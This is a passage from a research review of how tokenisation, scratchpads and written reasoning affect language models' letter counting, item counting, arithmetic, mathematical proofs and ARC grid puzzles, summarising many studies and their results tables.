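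Larger models therefore seem better at using spelling within a forward pass, although Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the increase reflects computation or only spelling information stored in a form that probes can read more easily. The results for word length differed from those for letters. Probes could not usefully recover a word's length at the word itself but recovered it well at the end of the question, so the models apparently worked out the length only when the question asked for it.

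### Different tokens for the same word

The same word can have different tokens for reasons other than a leading space. "Unbelievable", for example, can be a single token or un|bel|ievable. This variety may help models learn to spell, according to earlier research that Uzan and Pinter (2026) review in *CHARBENCH*. But a model also has to learn that the different tokens stand for the same word.

Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, found signs that models do not fully learn this. They put brackets around some words in news articles and told open models from four families to replace only those words. In more than 11,000 trials, the models sometimes wrote different tokens that spelled the original word. The researchers call these "phantom edits" and suggest that the models treated a new token as a new word. In the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3,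 72.2% of the phantom edits exchanged one single token for another. The researchers attribute this largely to pairs of tokens that differ only by a leading space.

The brackets could explain some of these cases more simply. A word directly after a bracket has no space before it, so a model that copies the word without the bracket may have to use the other token. Blocking the tokens involved reduced phantom edits to between 0 and 5% of trials, and most models then left fewer words unchanged. But a model that cannot easily write the original word is likely to write a different one anyway, so this is weak evidence that the tokens had been suppressing an ability to reason.

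### The same letters in four formats

Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, tested how well models count letters when the same string is split into tokens in different ways. They generated random strings of a's and b's, 1,000 for each range of lengths, and wrote each string in four formats. Without separators, the GPT-4o tokeniser merges two to four letters into a token. With spaces or commas between the letters, it puts each letter in a separate token, often together with the separator. With quotation marks and commas, each letter gets its own token.

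The table shows how often GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, counted the b's correctly when it answered at once and when it was told to keep a written running count.

| Format | 10–20 letters, at once | 10–20, running count | 20–30, at once | 20–30, running count | 30–40, at once | 30–40, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abba | 33.2% | 47.7% | 14.0% | 9.4% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| a b b a | 45.9% | 63.7% | 17.6% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 18.6% |
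| a, b, b, a | 63.6% | 69.3% | 32.8% | 56.1% | 13.9% | 42.3% |
| "a", "b", "b", "a" | 58.3% | 96.5% | 30.2% | 90.0% | 12.6% | 70.8% |

Zhang and colleagues report accuracy differences of "up to 80%", meaning percentage points. The largest gap, between 9.4% and 90.0%, is for strings of 20 to 30 letters with a running count. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025), a follow-up with more models, gives the same gap as 80.6 points.

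In that range of lengths, separating the letters raised accuracy from 14.0% to 30.2% when the model answered immediately. Keeping a running count without separating the letters lowered accuracy from 14.0% to 9.4%. Doing both raised it to 90.0%. A running count helps only if the model adds the right number at each step, and a token such as "abaa" does not show how many a's it contains. In the errors that Zhang and colleagues examined for the longest unseparated strings, the model always counted too few letters, as it would if it missed some of the letters inside its tokens.

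Uzan and Pinter object that separators make the input longer and less like the text a model has learned from. The four formats include no control that adds the same number of symbols without separating the letters, as Singh and Strouse had done for numbers. The strings are also an extreme case, because the model has had less chance to learn the spelling of "abaa" than of "berry".

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, depended less on the format. When it kept a running count, it got the number of b's right in 54.4% of the longest strings without separators and 94.2% of those with commas. It did slightly worse with quotation marks than with commas, possibly because the extra symbols made its written steps much longer.

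GPT-4o mini also counted some letters better than others. When strings of 80 to 100 letters drawn from z, b, r and e were written with quotation marks, it counted the z's correctly 61.6% of the time and the e's 51.9%. Both letters had their own tokens in this format, so the way the text was split cannot explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the embeddings of common letters such as e carry more unrelated information, which makes the letters harder to pick out.

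### Which words cause errors

Most questions about letters concern ordinary words. For CharBench, Uzan and Pinter sampled 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a collection of text and asked seven models, the strongest being GPT-4o, four kinds of question about them. They then calculated how accuracy correlated with various properties of the word. The table shows these correlations, averaged over the seven models. Zero means no linear relationship, and a negative value means that accuracy tended to fall as the property increased.

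| Question | Accuracy | Word length | Correct answer | Number of tokens | Length of the token with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a letter occur? | 77.3% | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.05 | Not applicable |
| How many different letters are there? | 48.0% | −0.38 | −0.23 | −0.14 | Not applicable |
| Where does a letter first occur? | 43.6% | −0.19 | −0.31 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Where does it last occur? | 32.4% | −0.19 | 0.07 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

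Questions such as "How many r's are in strawberry?" were the easiest of the four types, and GPT-4o answered 89.5% of them correctly. Errors correlated mainly with how many times the letter occurred in the word and, more weakly, with the word's length. The number of tokens made almost no difference.

Uzan and Pinter conclude that longer tokens make a letter's position harder to identify. In GPT-4o, the length of the token containing the letter was the property most closely linked to errors, with correlations of about −0.25 for both first and last positions. Across all seven models together, however, the value of the correct answer had a stronger correlation than token length for first positions, and word length had a stronger one for last positions.

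Researchers disagree about how much tokenisation matters here. Uzan and Pinter cite Zhang and colleagues as finding it crucial, and *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024), a study of letter questions about 500 words, as finding it insignificant. The results conflict less than this suggests, because Zhang and colleagues compared hidden letters with visible ones, while CharBench mostly compares words whose letters are all hidden to some extent. Splitting a word into two tokens hides its letters about as well as splitting it into three, so a weak correlation between accuracy and the number of tokens doesn't show that hiding letters has no effect.

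The link with the true count may partly reflect guessing. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, found that small Gemma and Qwen models nearly always gave the same count, typically one, while small Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from random answers. A model that always answers "one" is right only when the letter occurs once, however the word is split into tokens.

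Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, found a stronger relationship between token count and accuracy when they asked recent open models to count all the letters in a string. Without written reasoning, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so length may account for some or all of this drop.

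To control for length, Larni and colleagues compared each English word with a string of random letters of the same length. The tokenisers cut the random strings into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 letters per token against 3.2 for English. Across all tasks and models, most of the 197 comparisons showed no clear difference, but the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 that did. Familiarity would have favoured the English words, so the likelier explanation is that shorter tokens make individual letters more visible.

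The popular explanation of the strawberry error, that tokens hide letters from the model, is partly right. Tokens of several letters make the letters harder to use, especially when the model has had little chance to learn a token's spelling. But models learn much of the spelling of common words, and the number of tokens in a word poorly predicts whether they will count a given letter in it correctly. Hidden letters also cannot explain errors in counting items when each item is a single token.

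### Ten apples

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" appeared in a list that repeated it ten times, separated by spaces. Every list was exactly ten tokens long, one per word, so the models could count the words without knowing the letters inside them. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 answered 8, the 3-billion-parameter version answered 14, and the smallest Qwen 2.5 model answered 8. The two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

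The 1-billion-parameter Llama answered incorrectly, but probes could recover the number of apples almost perfectly from nearly every layer. Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to particular components near the end of the models and concluded that the models represent the count correctly before a late component overwrites it. Datta and colleagues found a similar pattern for letters in words.

The experiments clearly show that these models held information related to the right answer, but not that they had the answer ready to give. In the smaller Llama, the leading number just before the component acted was 12, not 10, and switching the component off left the answer at 8. In the larger Llama, replacing the component's output with an average value changed the answer from 14 to 11, which was closer but still wrong. The probes may also have read something other than a count, because every extra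 apple made the prompt longer.

Small changes to the list affected whether the models counted correctly, which would not happen if they used a general counting procedure. The larger Llama counted correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the apples. The smaller one did not, but it counted correctly when the list repeated the digit 1 or 0 instead of a word. When a banana replaced the fifth apple, the two Qwen models that could count ten apples answered 10 or 8 instead of 9.

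### How far models can count

*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) measured how far 205 models could count without tools. Each prompt contained a sequence such as "a, a, a" and asked for the number of a's as a single number. The sequences started with one a and grew by one a at a time. A model's counting capacity is the length beyond which it no longer gives the exact number more than half the time.

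Every model whose limit could be determined eventually lost count. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy typically fell abruptly, from above 80% to below 20% over a span one-tenth as long as the model's limit. The table gives the limits of some recent models and the range from five repeated tests around the point of failure.

| Model | Counting capacity | Range in repeated tests |
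|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 to 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 96 to 114 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 159 to 179 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 317 | 328 to 341 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 | 348 to 370 |

The wrong answers often followed a pattern. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors, and in 32 of them its answer was exactly 100 too low. It made the same kind of error when it had to write the number in words, so writing out the digits was not the cause.

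The input format still affected how far models could count. One leading model counted a's up to 89 when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. Across 16 models and 11 formats, however, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in counting capacity (on a logarithmic scale), and format alone accounted for 6%. Among six open models with similar capacities, format accounted for 30% and the model for 39%.

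Dai and Fan also examined the internal states of those six models, which have 20 to 120 billion parameters. As in Venkatesh's experiments, probes could read the count more exactly from early layers than from the last one. To check that the models used this kind of information, Dai and Fan replaced the internal states of the last few items with those from a sequence of a different length. In 10 of 13 tests on one OpenAI model, the model continued counting from the other sequence's total. The same change worked in fewer than half of the tests on two other models. Beyond a model's counting limit, the probes no longer found an exact count anywhere, so the model's failure there is not only a failure to express a number it already has.

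When the list contained other items, these models gave the right count of the target only 10 to 48% of the time, even when it occurred far less often than their limit. With these mixed lists, probes could distinguish the number of target items from the length of the whole list, which was not possible with Venkatesh's lists.

### With and without written reasoning

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with their written reasoning switched on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although the models typically wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Some models improved a great deal and others got worse. When models had to follow four objects through a series of swaps, however, reasoning improved 12 of 13, by a median factor of 4.6.

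Dai and Fan attribute the contrast to what the model can write down. After each swap, it can note where the objects are and link the note to that swap. In a row of identical a's, a note such as "40 so far" does not show which a was the fortieth. A person would number the items or cross them off. A model could write a numbered copy, but when Dai and Fan asked two models only to copy the sequence, both began to make errors after a few hundred items.

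Zhang and colleagues' finding that a running count helps is consistent with this. Their strings had at most 40 letters in the main test, and the mixture of a's and b's helped the model track its position in the string. Their prompt also told the model to update the count at every step, an instruction Dai and Fan did not give. Dai and Fan tried few wordings, and none raised a model's capacity.

Reasoning usually helps models answer questions about words when spelling is the difficulty. In Larni and colleagues' test of string length, it raised accuracy on English words of six or more tokens from 46.2% to 75%. But the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 recognised palindromes correctly 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it.

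*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the most advanced models now answer the strawberry question correctly when asked directly, and presents signs that developers trained them on the question. In November 2025, slight variations, such as misspelling "strawberry" with an extra r, still produced errors in ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. These few examples were chosen because the models failed, so they do not show how common such errors were.

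Longer texts remain much harder for the open models that Larni and colleagues tested. They gave each model a document of 200 to 500 words and asked for the text between two numbered character positions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with written reasoning, returned exactly the right passage 6.75% of the time. The English documents averaged 2,128 characters, so even a model that could spell every token would often have had to count well past 627, the highest limit that Dai and Fan measured.

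## Late 2024 to 2026: written reasoning, and the mathematics that text suits well

Part of the difficulty of arithmetic remains however the digits are grouped into tokens, even when each digit has its own. The sums 4999 + 5000 and 4999 + 5001 differ only in the last digit of the second number, but the first answer is 9999 and the second is 10000. A model that writes from left to right must therefore compute whether the last column produces a carry before it can write the first digit. If it answers immediately, it must compute in one forward pass every carry that could reach that digit.

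When two numbers are added, a column whose digits total 10 or more always sends a carry to the left, and one whose digits total 8 or less never does. A column that totals exactly 9 sends a carry only if it receives one from the right. In 4999 + 5000, all four columns total 9, so changing 5000 to 5001 starts a carry at the right-hand end that runs through the whole number.

Long chains like this are rare in random sums, because only ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9. A model could therefore do fairly well by looking only one column ahead, and *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that language models do this. With two numbers, the next column leaves the carry undecided 10% of the time. When a sum has *k* numbers (up to ten), the carry can be as large as *k* − 1, and the chance that the next column leaves it undecided is

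(*k* − 1)/10.

For four numbers that is already 30%, which would explain why models find it harder to add several numbers than to add two.

A fixed number of layers can still be enough for long carries. Electronic adders combine neighbouring columns in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, which lets them work out the carries across 64 columns in about six rounds. A model with dozens of layers could do something similar, but it may never learn such a method in training.

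### Scratchpads, reversed answers and marked positions

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed models' failures at long addition to the single forward pass, and let the model write out its working, which they called a scratchpad, before the answer. For 29 + 57, the model first wrote that 9 and 7 give 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2, 5 and the carry give 8, and finally the answer 86. Each step needs only two digits and a carry, all of which are already in the text.

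They took models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters, already trained on ordinary text, and trained them further on 100,000 additions of up to eight digits. Without a scratchpad, even the largest model failed to learn addition. With one, models above a certain size learned it and also solved some sums of nine and ten digits, longer than any in training. Tokenisation cannot explain the difference, because spaces between the digits gave each digit its own token in both cases.

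Writing out steps helps only if the model has learned to write them correctly. When Nye and colleagues used just 374 programming tasks to train a much larger model to predict the output of Python programs, it was right 5% of the time with a scratchpad and 10% without one.

Another remedy was to reverse the digits of the answer. Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, had models write the units first, so that 128 + 367 = 495 became 128 + 367 = 594. They state the carry argument as two lemmas. Any method that writes the leading digit first must have access to all the digits of both numbers from the start, whereas one that writes the units first needs only two digits and a carry at each step.

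Their model had 10.6 million parameters, read single characters and learned from scratch to add numbers of up to three digits. With answers written in the normal order, its accuracy levelled off at just over 85%, even with 10,000 examples. With reversed answers, it went from failing to adding perfectly somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. A short scratchpad reduced the number of examples needed to 2,000, and a detailed one to 1,000. The model was still almost perfect when the training examples left out 500 of the numbers entirely, so it had not simply memorised the sums.

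Lee and colleagues also filled the short scratchpad with random digits and carries. The model needed more examples but eventually reached full accuracy, which it never did when it wrote the answer's digits in the normal order without a scratchpad. Some of the benefit of a scratchpad therefore seems to come from the extra forward passes, whatever the model writes during them.

Reversing the answer is less useful for a model that has already learned numbers in the usual order, and Lee and colleagues found it could lower the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3. It also does not make a model learn addition the way a child does. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained small models to add four numbers, and the models learned the leading digits before the units even when they wrote the units first.

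In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) thought that lining up the digits was harder for a model than adding them. In the simplest design, a model has a learned embedding for each position in the text, counted from the beginning, so digits with the same place value have unrelated positions. McLeish and colleagues added an embedding for each digit's position counted from the start of its number. The table shows both counts for 34 + 52 = 86, with all three numbers written units first, as in their experiments.

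| Symbol | 4 | 3 | + | 2 | 5 | = | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Position in the number | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

All the units now share position 1 and all the tens share position 2. During training, the count began at a random number from 1 to 100, so the model also learned embeddings for positions that short numbers never reach.

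After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, the best models added 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. They still worked at 120 digits, six times the training length, whereas the previous record was two and a half times. The written place values that Nogueira and colleagues tried did not help models generalise nearly as far. Written place values also lengthen the input and the answer, while McLeish and colleagues' embeddings add no tokens or forward passes. The embeddings' advantage over other position embeddings must therefore come from the information about place value. But these models learned only arithmetic and similar exercises, and they needed their numbers written backwards.

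### Addition inside a model

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku uses parallel paths to add small numbers such as 36 and 59 in a single forward pass, without any of these aids. One path estimates the sum at around 92. Another works out that the last digit is 5, because numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

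This method needs no separate carry. As long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the last digit is enough to identify it. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which it had presumably learned from people's written explanations. Anthropic cautions that its tools capture only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts.

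Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three open models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found that the models represent a number *a* partly as a point on a line, which gives its size, and partly as a point on several circles:

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The line and circles together form a kind of helix. On the circle with *T* = 10, numbers with the same last digit share a point, and each step of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees. The number 36 lies at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is the same direction as 180 degrees, the point for numbers that end in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm because it works like moving the hand of a clock.

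To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran a model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal state for that number with the helix for the right one. The helix had most of the effect of the right number's full internal state in restoring the model's preference for the correct answer, and more than twice the effect of an equally complex curve without circles. In GPT-J, the middle layers build the helix for the sum and the later layers turn it into an answer. How the middle layers combine two helices into one is still unknown.

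The work covers only numbers that are single tokens, for which the tokeniser causes no difficulty. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that a model with single-digit tokens, such as Gemma 2, must need another method to combine the digits. The evidence for the Clock algorithm was also weaker in Llama 3.1, which got 98% of the sums right, than in the other two models, which got about 80%. Models may well use several methods at once to add numbers.

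### Multiplication with every digit visible

Multiplication gets harder much faster than addition as numbers grow. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that adding two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n* column sums, while multiplying them takes about *n*² single-digit products. For 15-digit numbers, that means 15 sums or 225 products.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied the case of two four-digit numbers. They gave every digit its own token and wrote all numbers units first, which removes both the problem of hidden digits and that of writing the leading digit too early. If the digits of the two numbers are *a*₀, *a*₁, … and *b*₀, *b*₁, …, starting from the units, digit *k* of the product comes from

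*s*ₖ = the sum of all *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*,

*t*ₖ = *s*ₖ + the carry from the previous digit.

The digit is the remainder of *t*ₖ after division by 10, and the new carry is *t*ₖ divided by 10, rounded down. For 12 × 34, the first total is 2 × 4 = 8. The second is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives a 0 and a carry of 1. The third is 1 × 3 plus the carry, or 4, so the product is 408. With four-digit numbers, digit 3 depends on ten of the sixteen digit products, including those that affect it through carries.

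A two-layer model trained on about 80,000 of these multiplications got only about 1% of the answers right, and a 12-layer model did no better. Both got about 80% of the individual digits right, but their errors were concentrated in the middle of the number. If the errors had been spread evenly, about one answer in six would have been entirely correct. The models soon learned the first two digits and the last, and eventually the third, but never the four in between.

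Bai and colleagues then trained the same two-layer model with a method called implicit chain of thought. The training examples at first included the full working between question and answer, and after each round the researchers deleted eight more tokens of it, until none was left. The model then multiplied four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy without writing any steps. Its first layer computed products of digit pairs and stored them at different positions in the text, and its second layer collected the products needed for each digit of the answer.

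Two layers therefore provide enough computation for this task. The failed models received every digit and had the capacity to multiply, but ordinary training did not lead them to a working method. In a further experiment, Bai and colleagues kept the ordinary examples and only added the running total *t*ₖ as a second training target, which raised accuracy to 99%. An immediate wrong answer can thus result from what the model failed to learn or from too few layers, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

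Model size may help more than these experiments suggest. Bai and colleagues cite a model with 2 billion parameters, far larger than their own, that reached 95% after training on multiplication.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) blames serialisation. Every step of long multiplication on paper involves only neighbouring digits, but writing the problem as one line separates them, and the paper argues that the long-range dependence arises only from this. When the digit products were laid out in a two-dimensional grid, a network needed only 321 parameters to multiply. But that network was designed around the steps of long multiplication, so its success does not show that a language model would benefit from receiving the same grid as text.

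Each written step also has to be small enough for the model to carry out. The six-layer model in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) split 983 × 43 into 900 × 40, 900 × 3 and so on, and wrote the partial products correctly. It then had to sum as many as nine of them in a single step, and it got no multi-digit multiplication right. The same model added two numbers almost perfectly, so adding the products two at a time would probably have worked.

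### Leading models with and without written reasoning

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Since then, developers have trained models to write long reasoning of their own, whereas Nye and colleagues had to prescribe every step.

In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps with arithmetic. They gave eight leading models of 2025 nine kinds of task, with 500 problems each and numbers of up to 15 significant digits. With or without reasoning, all the models found the largest or smallest of up to five numbers at least 95% of the time, and sorted them about as well. The table shows how often four of the models gave exactly the right answer to a calculation. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do not let users switch reasoning off completely, so "without" means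 the lowest setting for those two.

| Model | Addition, without | Addition, with | Multiplication, without | Multiplication, with | Division, without | Division, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% | 14.2% | 97.8% | 6.6% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% | 20.2% | 63.6% | 16.4% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 91.0% | 20.6% | 42.2% | 21.8% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2% | 84.0% | 13.6% | 27.8% | 17.4% | 31.6% |

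In Kreitner and colleagues' tests, models without reasoning got between 18% and 50% of additions wrong when scored on exact answers. The researchers describe addition as almost perfectly solved, which is true by their main score. That score gives credit for the correct leading digits before the first error.

Reasoning made GPT-5 almost perfect at multiplication, but it required many tokens. Kreitner and colleagues report 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation, though their averages vary more widely. GPT-5 averaged 8,749 tokens per multiplication. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B averaged only 1,820 and got 87.2% right, while Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 13,698 and got about a quarter right. The researchers conclude that models need a better way to encode numbers, and propose one called BitTokens.

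Without reasoning, the Gemini models, which have single-digit tokens, were no better at multiplication than GPT-5 and DeepSeek v3.1, which have three-digit tokens. These models differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of tokens. Small models that Kreitner and colleagues trained got 78.4% of multiplications right with single-digit tokens and 29.0% with three-digit tokens. Their training examples went from easy to hard. Without that ordering, the single-digit model's score for leading digits fell from 89% to 48%, which fits Bai and colleagues' finding that much of the difficulty lies in learning a method.

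Newer models have moved the limit only a little. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026) reports that, without written reasoning, most models now solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications, but even the leading ones still cannot do five-digit multiplication.

Written reasoning and calculators can both turn a wrong answer into a right one, but they work differently. In written reasoning, the model works out every intermediate digit itself. With a calculator, or a short program that other software runs, it has to recognise which calculation to do, copy the numbers correctly and copy the result back. The model no longer handles the carries, and tokenisation matters only for the copying. A high score with a calculator therefore does not measure how well a model adds or multiplies.

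It can be hard to tell from outside which of the two a commercial model has used. Kreitner and colleagues prohibited calculators and other tools in their instructions, and found no sign of them in the reasoning they could read. But they could not rule out hidden tools in the commercial models, so they treat those scores as an upper limit.

### Mathematics that already has a written form

Research mathematics is far more abstract than multiplication, but it suits a line of text much better. Mathematicians name the objects they work with, and later steps refer to earlier ones by name, as in "by Lemma 2". A reader can find Lemma 2 however far back it is. In a grid written row by row, the cell above has no name, and the model can find it only by its position.

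Geometry can be put into such a form, even though people approach it through pictures. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that receives each problem as a few statements in a formal language, with no diagram. The statements might specify, for example, that *A*, *B* and *C* form a triangle in which *AB* = *AC*. A program applies the rules of geometry to derive whatever follows. If that doesn't solve the problem, a language model suggests an addition to the figure.

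To prove that the angles at *B* and *C* are equal in a triangle where *AB* = *AC*, for instance, the language model can add the midpoint *D* of the side *BC*. The three sides of triangle *ABD* then match those of triangle *ACD*, so their angles match too. A person would see from a drawing that the line *AD* might help, whereas AlphaGeometry's language model had learned which additions are useful from millions of computer-generated proofs.

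AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The rule-applying program solved 14 on its own, so the language model's suggestions accounted for the other 11. GPT-4, which wrote its proofs in ordinary language, solved none. Text alone was evidently not enough in 2024. The formal language helped partly because a program could reason in it without error, but people had to translate the problems into it first, and it could not express every kind of geometry problem.

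By 2026, general-purpose reasoning had gone much further. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder (2026) in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. The problem concerns a drawing of dots, but coordinates turn it into text without losing anything that a proof needs. Two points (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂) are one unit apart exactly when

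(*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)² = 1.

Text suits the polynomial Hirsch conjecture better than a picture does. The conjecture held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron, a flat-sided shape. Nobody can draw such a shape, but mathematicians describe it as a list of inequalities, one for each side. Huiberts (2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof in November 2026, and that it passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

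These results show that language models can solve highly abstract problems written as a line of tokens. It is harder to say how much mathematical notation helped, because these models also had far more training and computation than the models that failed on grids in 2023. A direct test would be to give one model the same theorem in good and in clumsy notation.

Models have also become reliable at long symbolic calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got the right final answer to 49, at an average cost of less than $3. Several of its answers had seemed wrong until the model found errors in the human solutions.

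## 2025 to 2026: grid puzzles given as text, images and code

A language model that fails an ARC puzzle may have reasoned badly or misread the grid. By 2025, many language models could accept images, so researchers could give them the same puzzle as text, an image or both, and compare the errors.

### Describing each picture first

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated reading from reasoning by dividing the work into two stages. In the first, a model saw one image at a time and described its objects, colours and shapes in words, so the descriptions could not contain hints about the rule connecting the images. In the second, a model received all the images with their descriptions and had to solve the puzzle. For comparison, a model also tried to solve each puzzle from the images alone.

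The puzzles came from three sets. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids and fewer colours. In ACRE, the model is shown which objects make a board light up and must predict what other combinations will do. In Bongard-LOGO, it is shown drawings that share a property and drawings that lack it, and must sort new drawings into the two groups.

| Puzzles | Model | Images only | Images and descriptions |
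|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

LLaVA-1.5 is an open model much weaker than GPT-4o. When GPT-4o wrote the ACRE descriptions and LLaVA-1.5 did the rest, accuracy rose to 82.5%, compared with 93% for GPT-4o alone. LLaVA-1.5 could evidently reason well enough to solve most of these puzzles once it had reliable descriptions of the pictures.

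Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on a sample of puzzles and assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong. They found that about 80% of the failures began with a misread image. By their counts, 103 of the 120 errors made by models that worked from images alone began this way.

This way of counting favours reading errors over reasoning errors, because a puzzle with a misread image counts only as a reading error. On the Mini-ARC sample, the descriptions reduced GPT-4o's reading errors from 39 to 24, but its reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. It apparently still failed about half of the puzzles it had stopped misreading.

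Wang and colleagues attribute the whole gain to better reading. But writing the descriptions also gave the models many extra forward passes, and the study had no control in which the models wrote just as much about something else. The test also used images, so it does not show how well the same models read a grid written as digits.

### Exact cells and whole shapes

Two studies from November 2025 compared text with images. In *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) prepared grids from five puzzles in four text formats and five image sizes. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same style as ARC-AGI-1. The researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe each grid in detail, and compared the description with the actual position of every important feature.

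A perfect description scored 100. For each feature, they subtracted a penalty,

penalty = *w* × (cells missed + cells wrongly included) / cells in the feature,

where *w* is the feature's importance for solving the puzzle. If a single dot has a weight of 15 and the model places it one cell too far to the right, it has missed one cell and wrongly included another, so it loses 30 points. A model that invents many cells can score below zero.

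| Format | How it writes a grid with rows 1 2 3 and 1 0 0 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | Each row in brackets, with commas between cells | 86.0 |
| Labelled columns | A: 11, B: 20, C: 30 | 78.3 |
| Digits with spaces | 1 2 3, then 1 0 0 on a new line | 73.5 |
| Labelled rows | R1: 123, R2: 100 | 70.6 |
| Images, five sizes | Coloured squares with coordinates printed on them | 42.7 to 60.2 |

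With labelled rows, Gemini put a green dot in column Q instead of column P. With labelled columns, it put two dots one row too high. Wen and colleagues see these errors as a bias towards the direction in which the text runs. A simpler reading is that Gemini got the labelled coordinate right and miscounted the other, which it had to find by counting cells.

With images, Gemini made a different kind of error, sometimes describing a single coloured cell as a block of two or four. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the model cutting the picture into patches whose edges do not line up with the cells. If they are right, the problem resembles the one caused by GPT-3's irregular number tokens.

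The ranking of formats is uncertain. Wen and colleagues ran one additional image size twice and got scores of 90 and 50 on one puzzle and −33 and 45 on another. JSON's lead over labelled columns is only about 8 points and is based on five grids.

For one of the five puzzles, Gemini also had to work out the rule and apply it. With rows, columns, JSON and an image all in the prompt, it typically got about 69% of the cells right, which still fails the puzzle because every cell must be correct. It got 42% with the image alone and 33% with rows and columns but no image. About half of the results behind the 33% came from a single badly mistaken rule, so that figure may be too low.

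In *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. They had each model state the rule in words and then apply it, and they varied the grid format separately for each step.

| Model | Text for both steps | Images to find the rule, text to apply it | Images for both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 13.5% | 6.25% |
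| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.25% | 38.75% | 23.75% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

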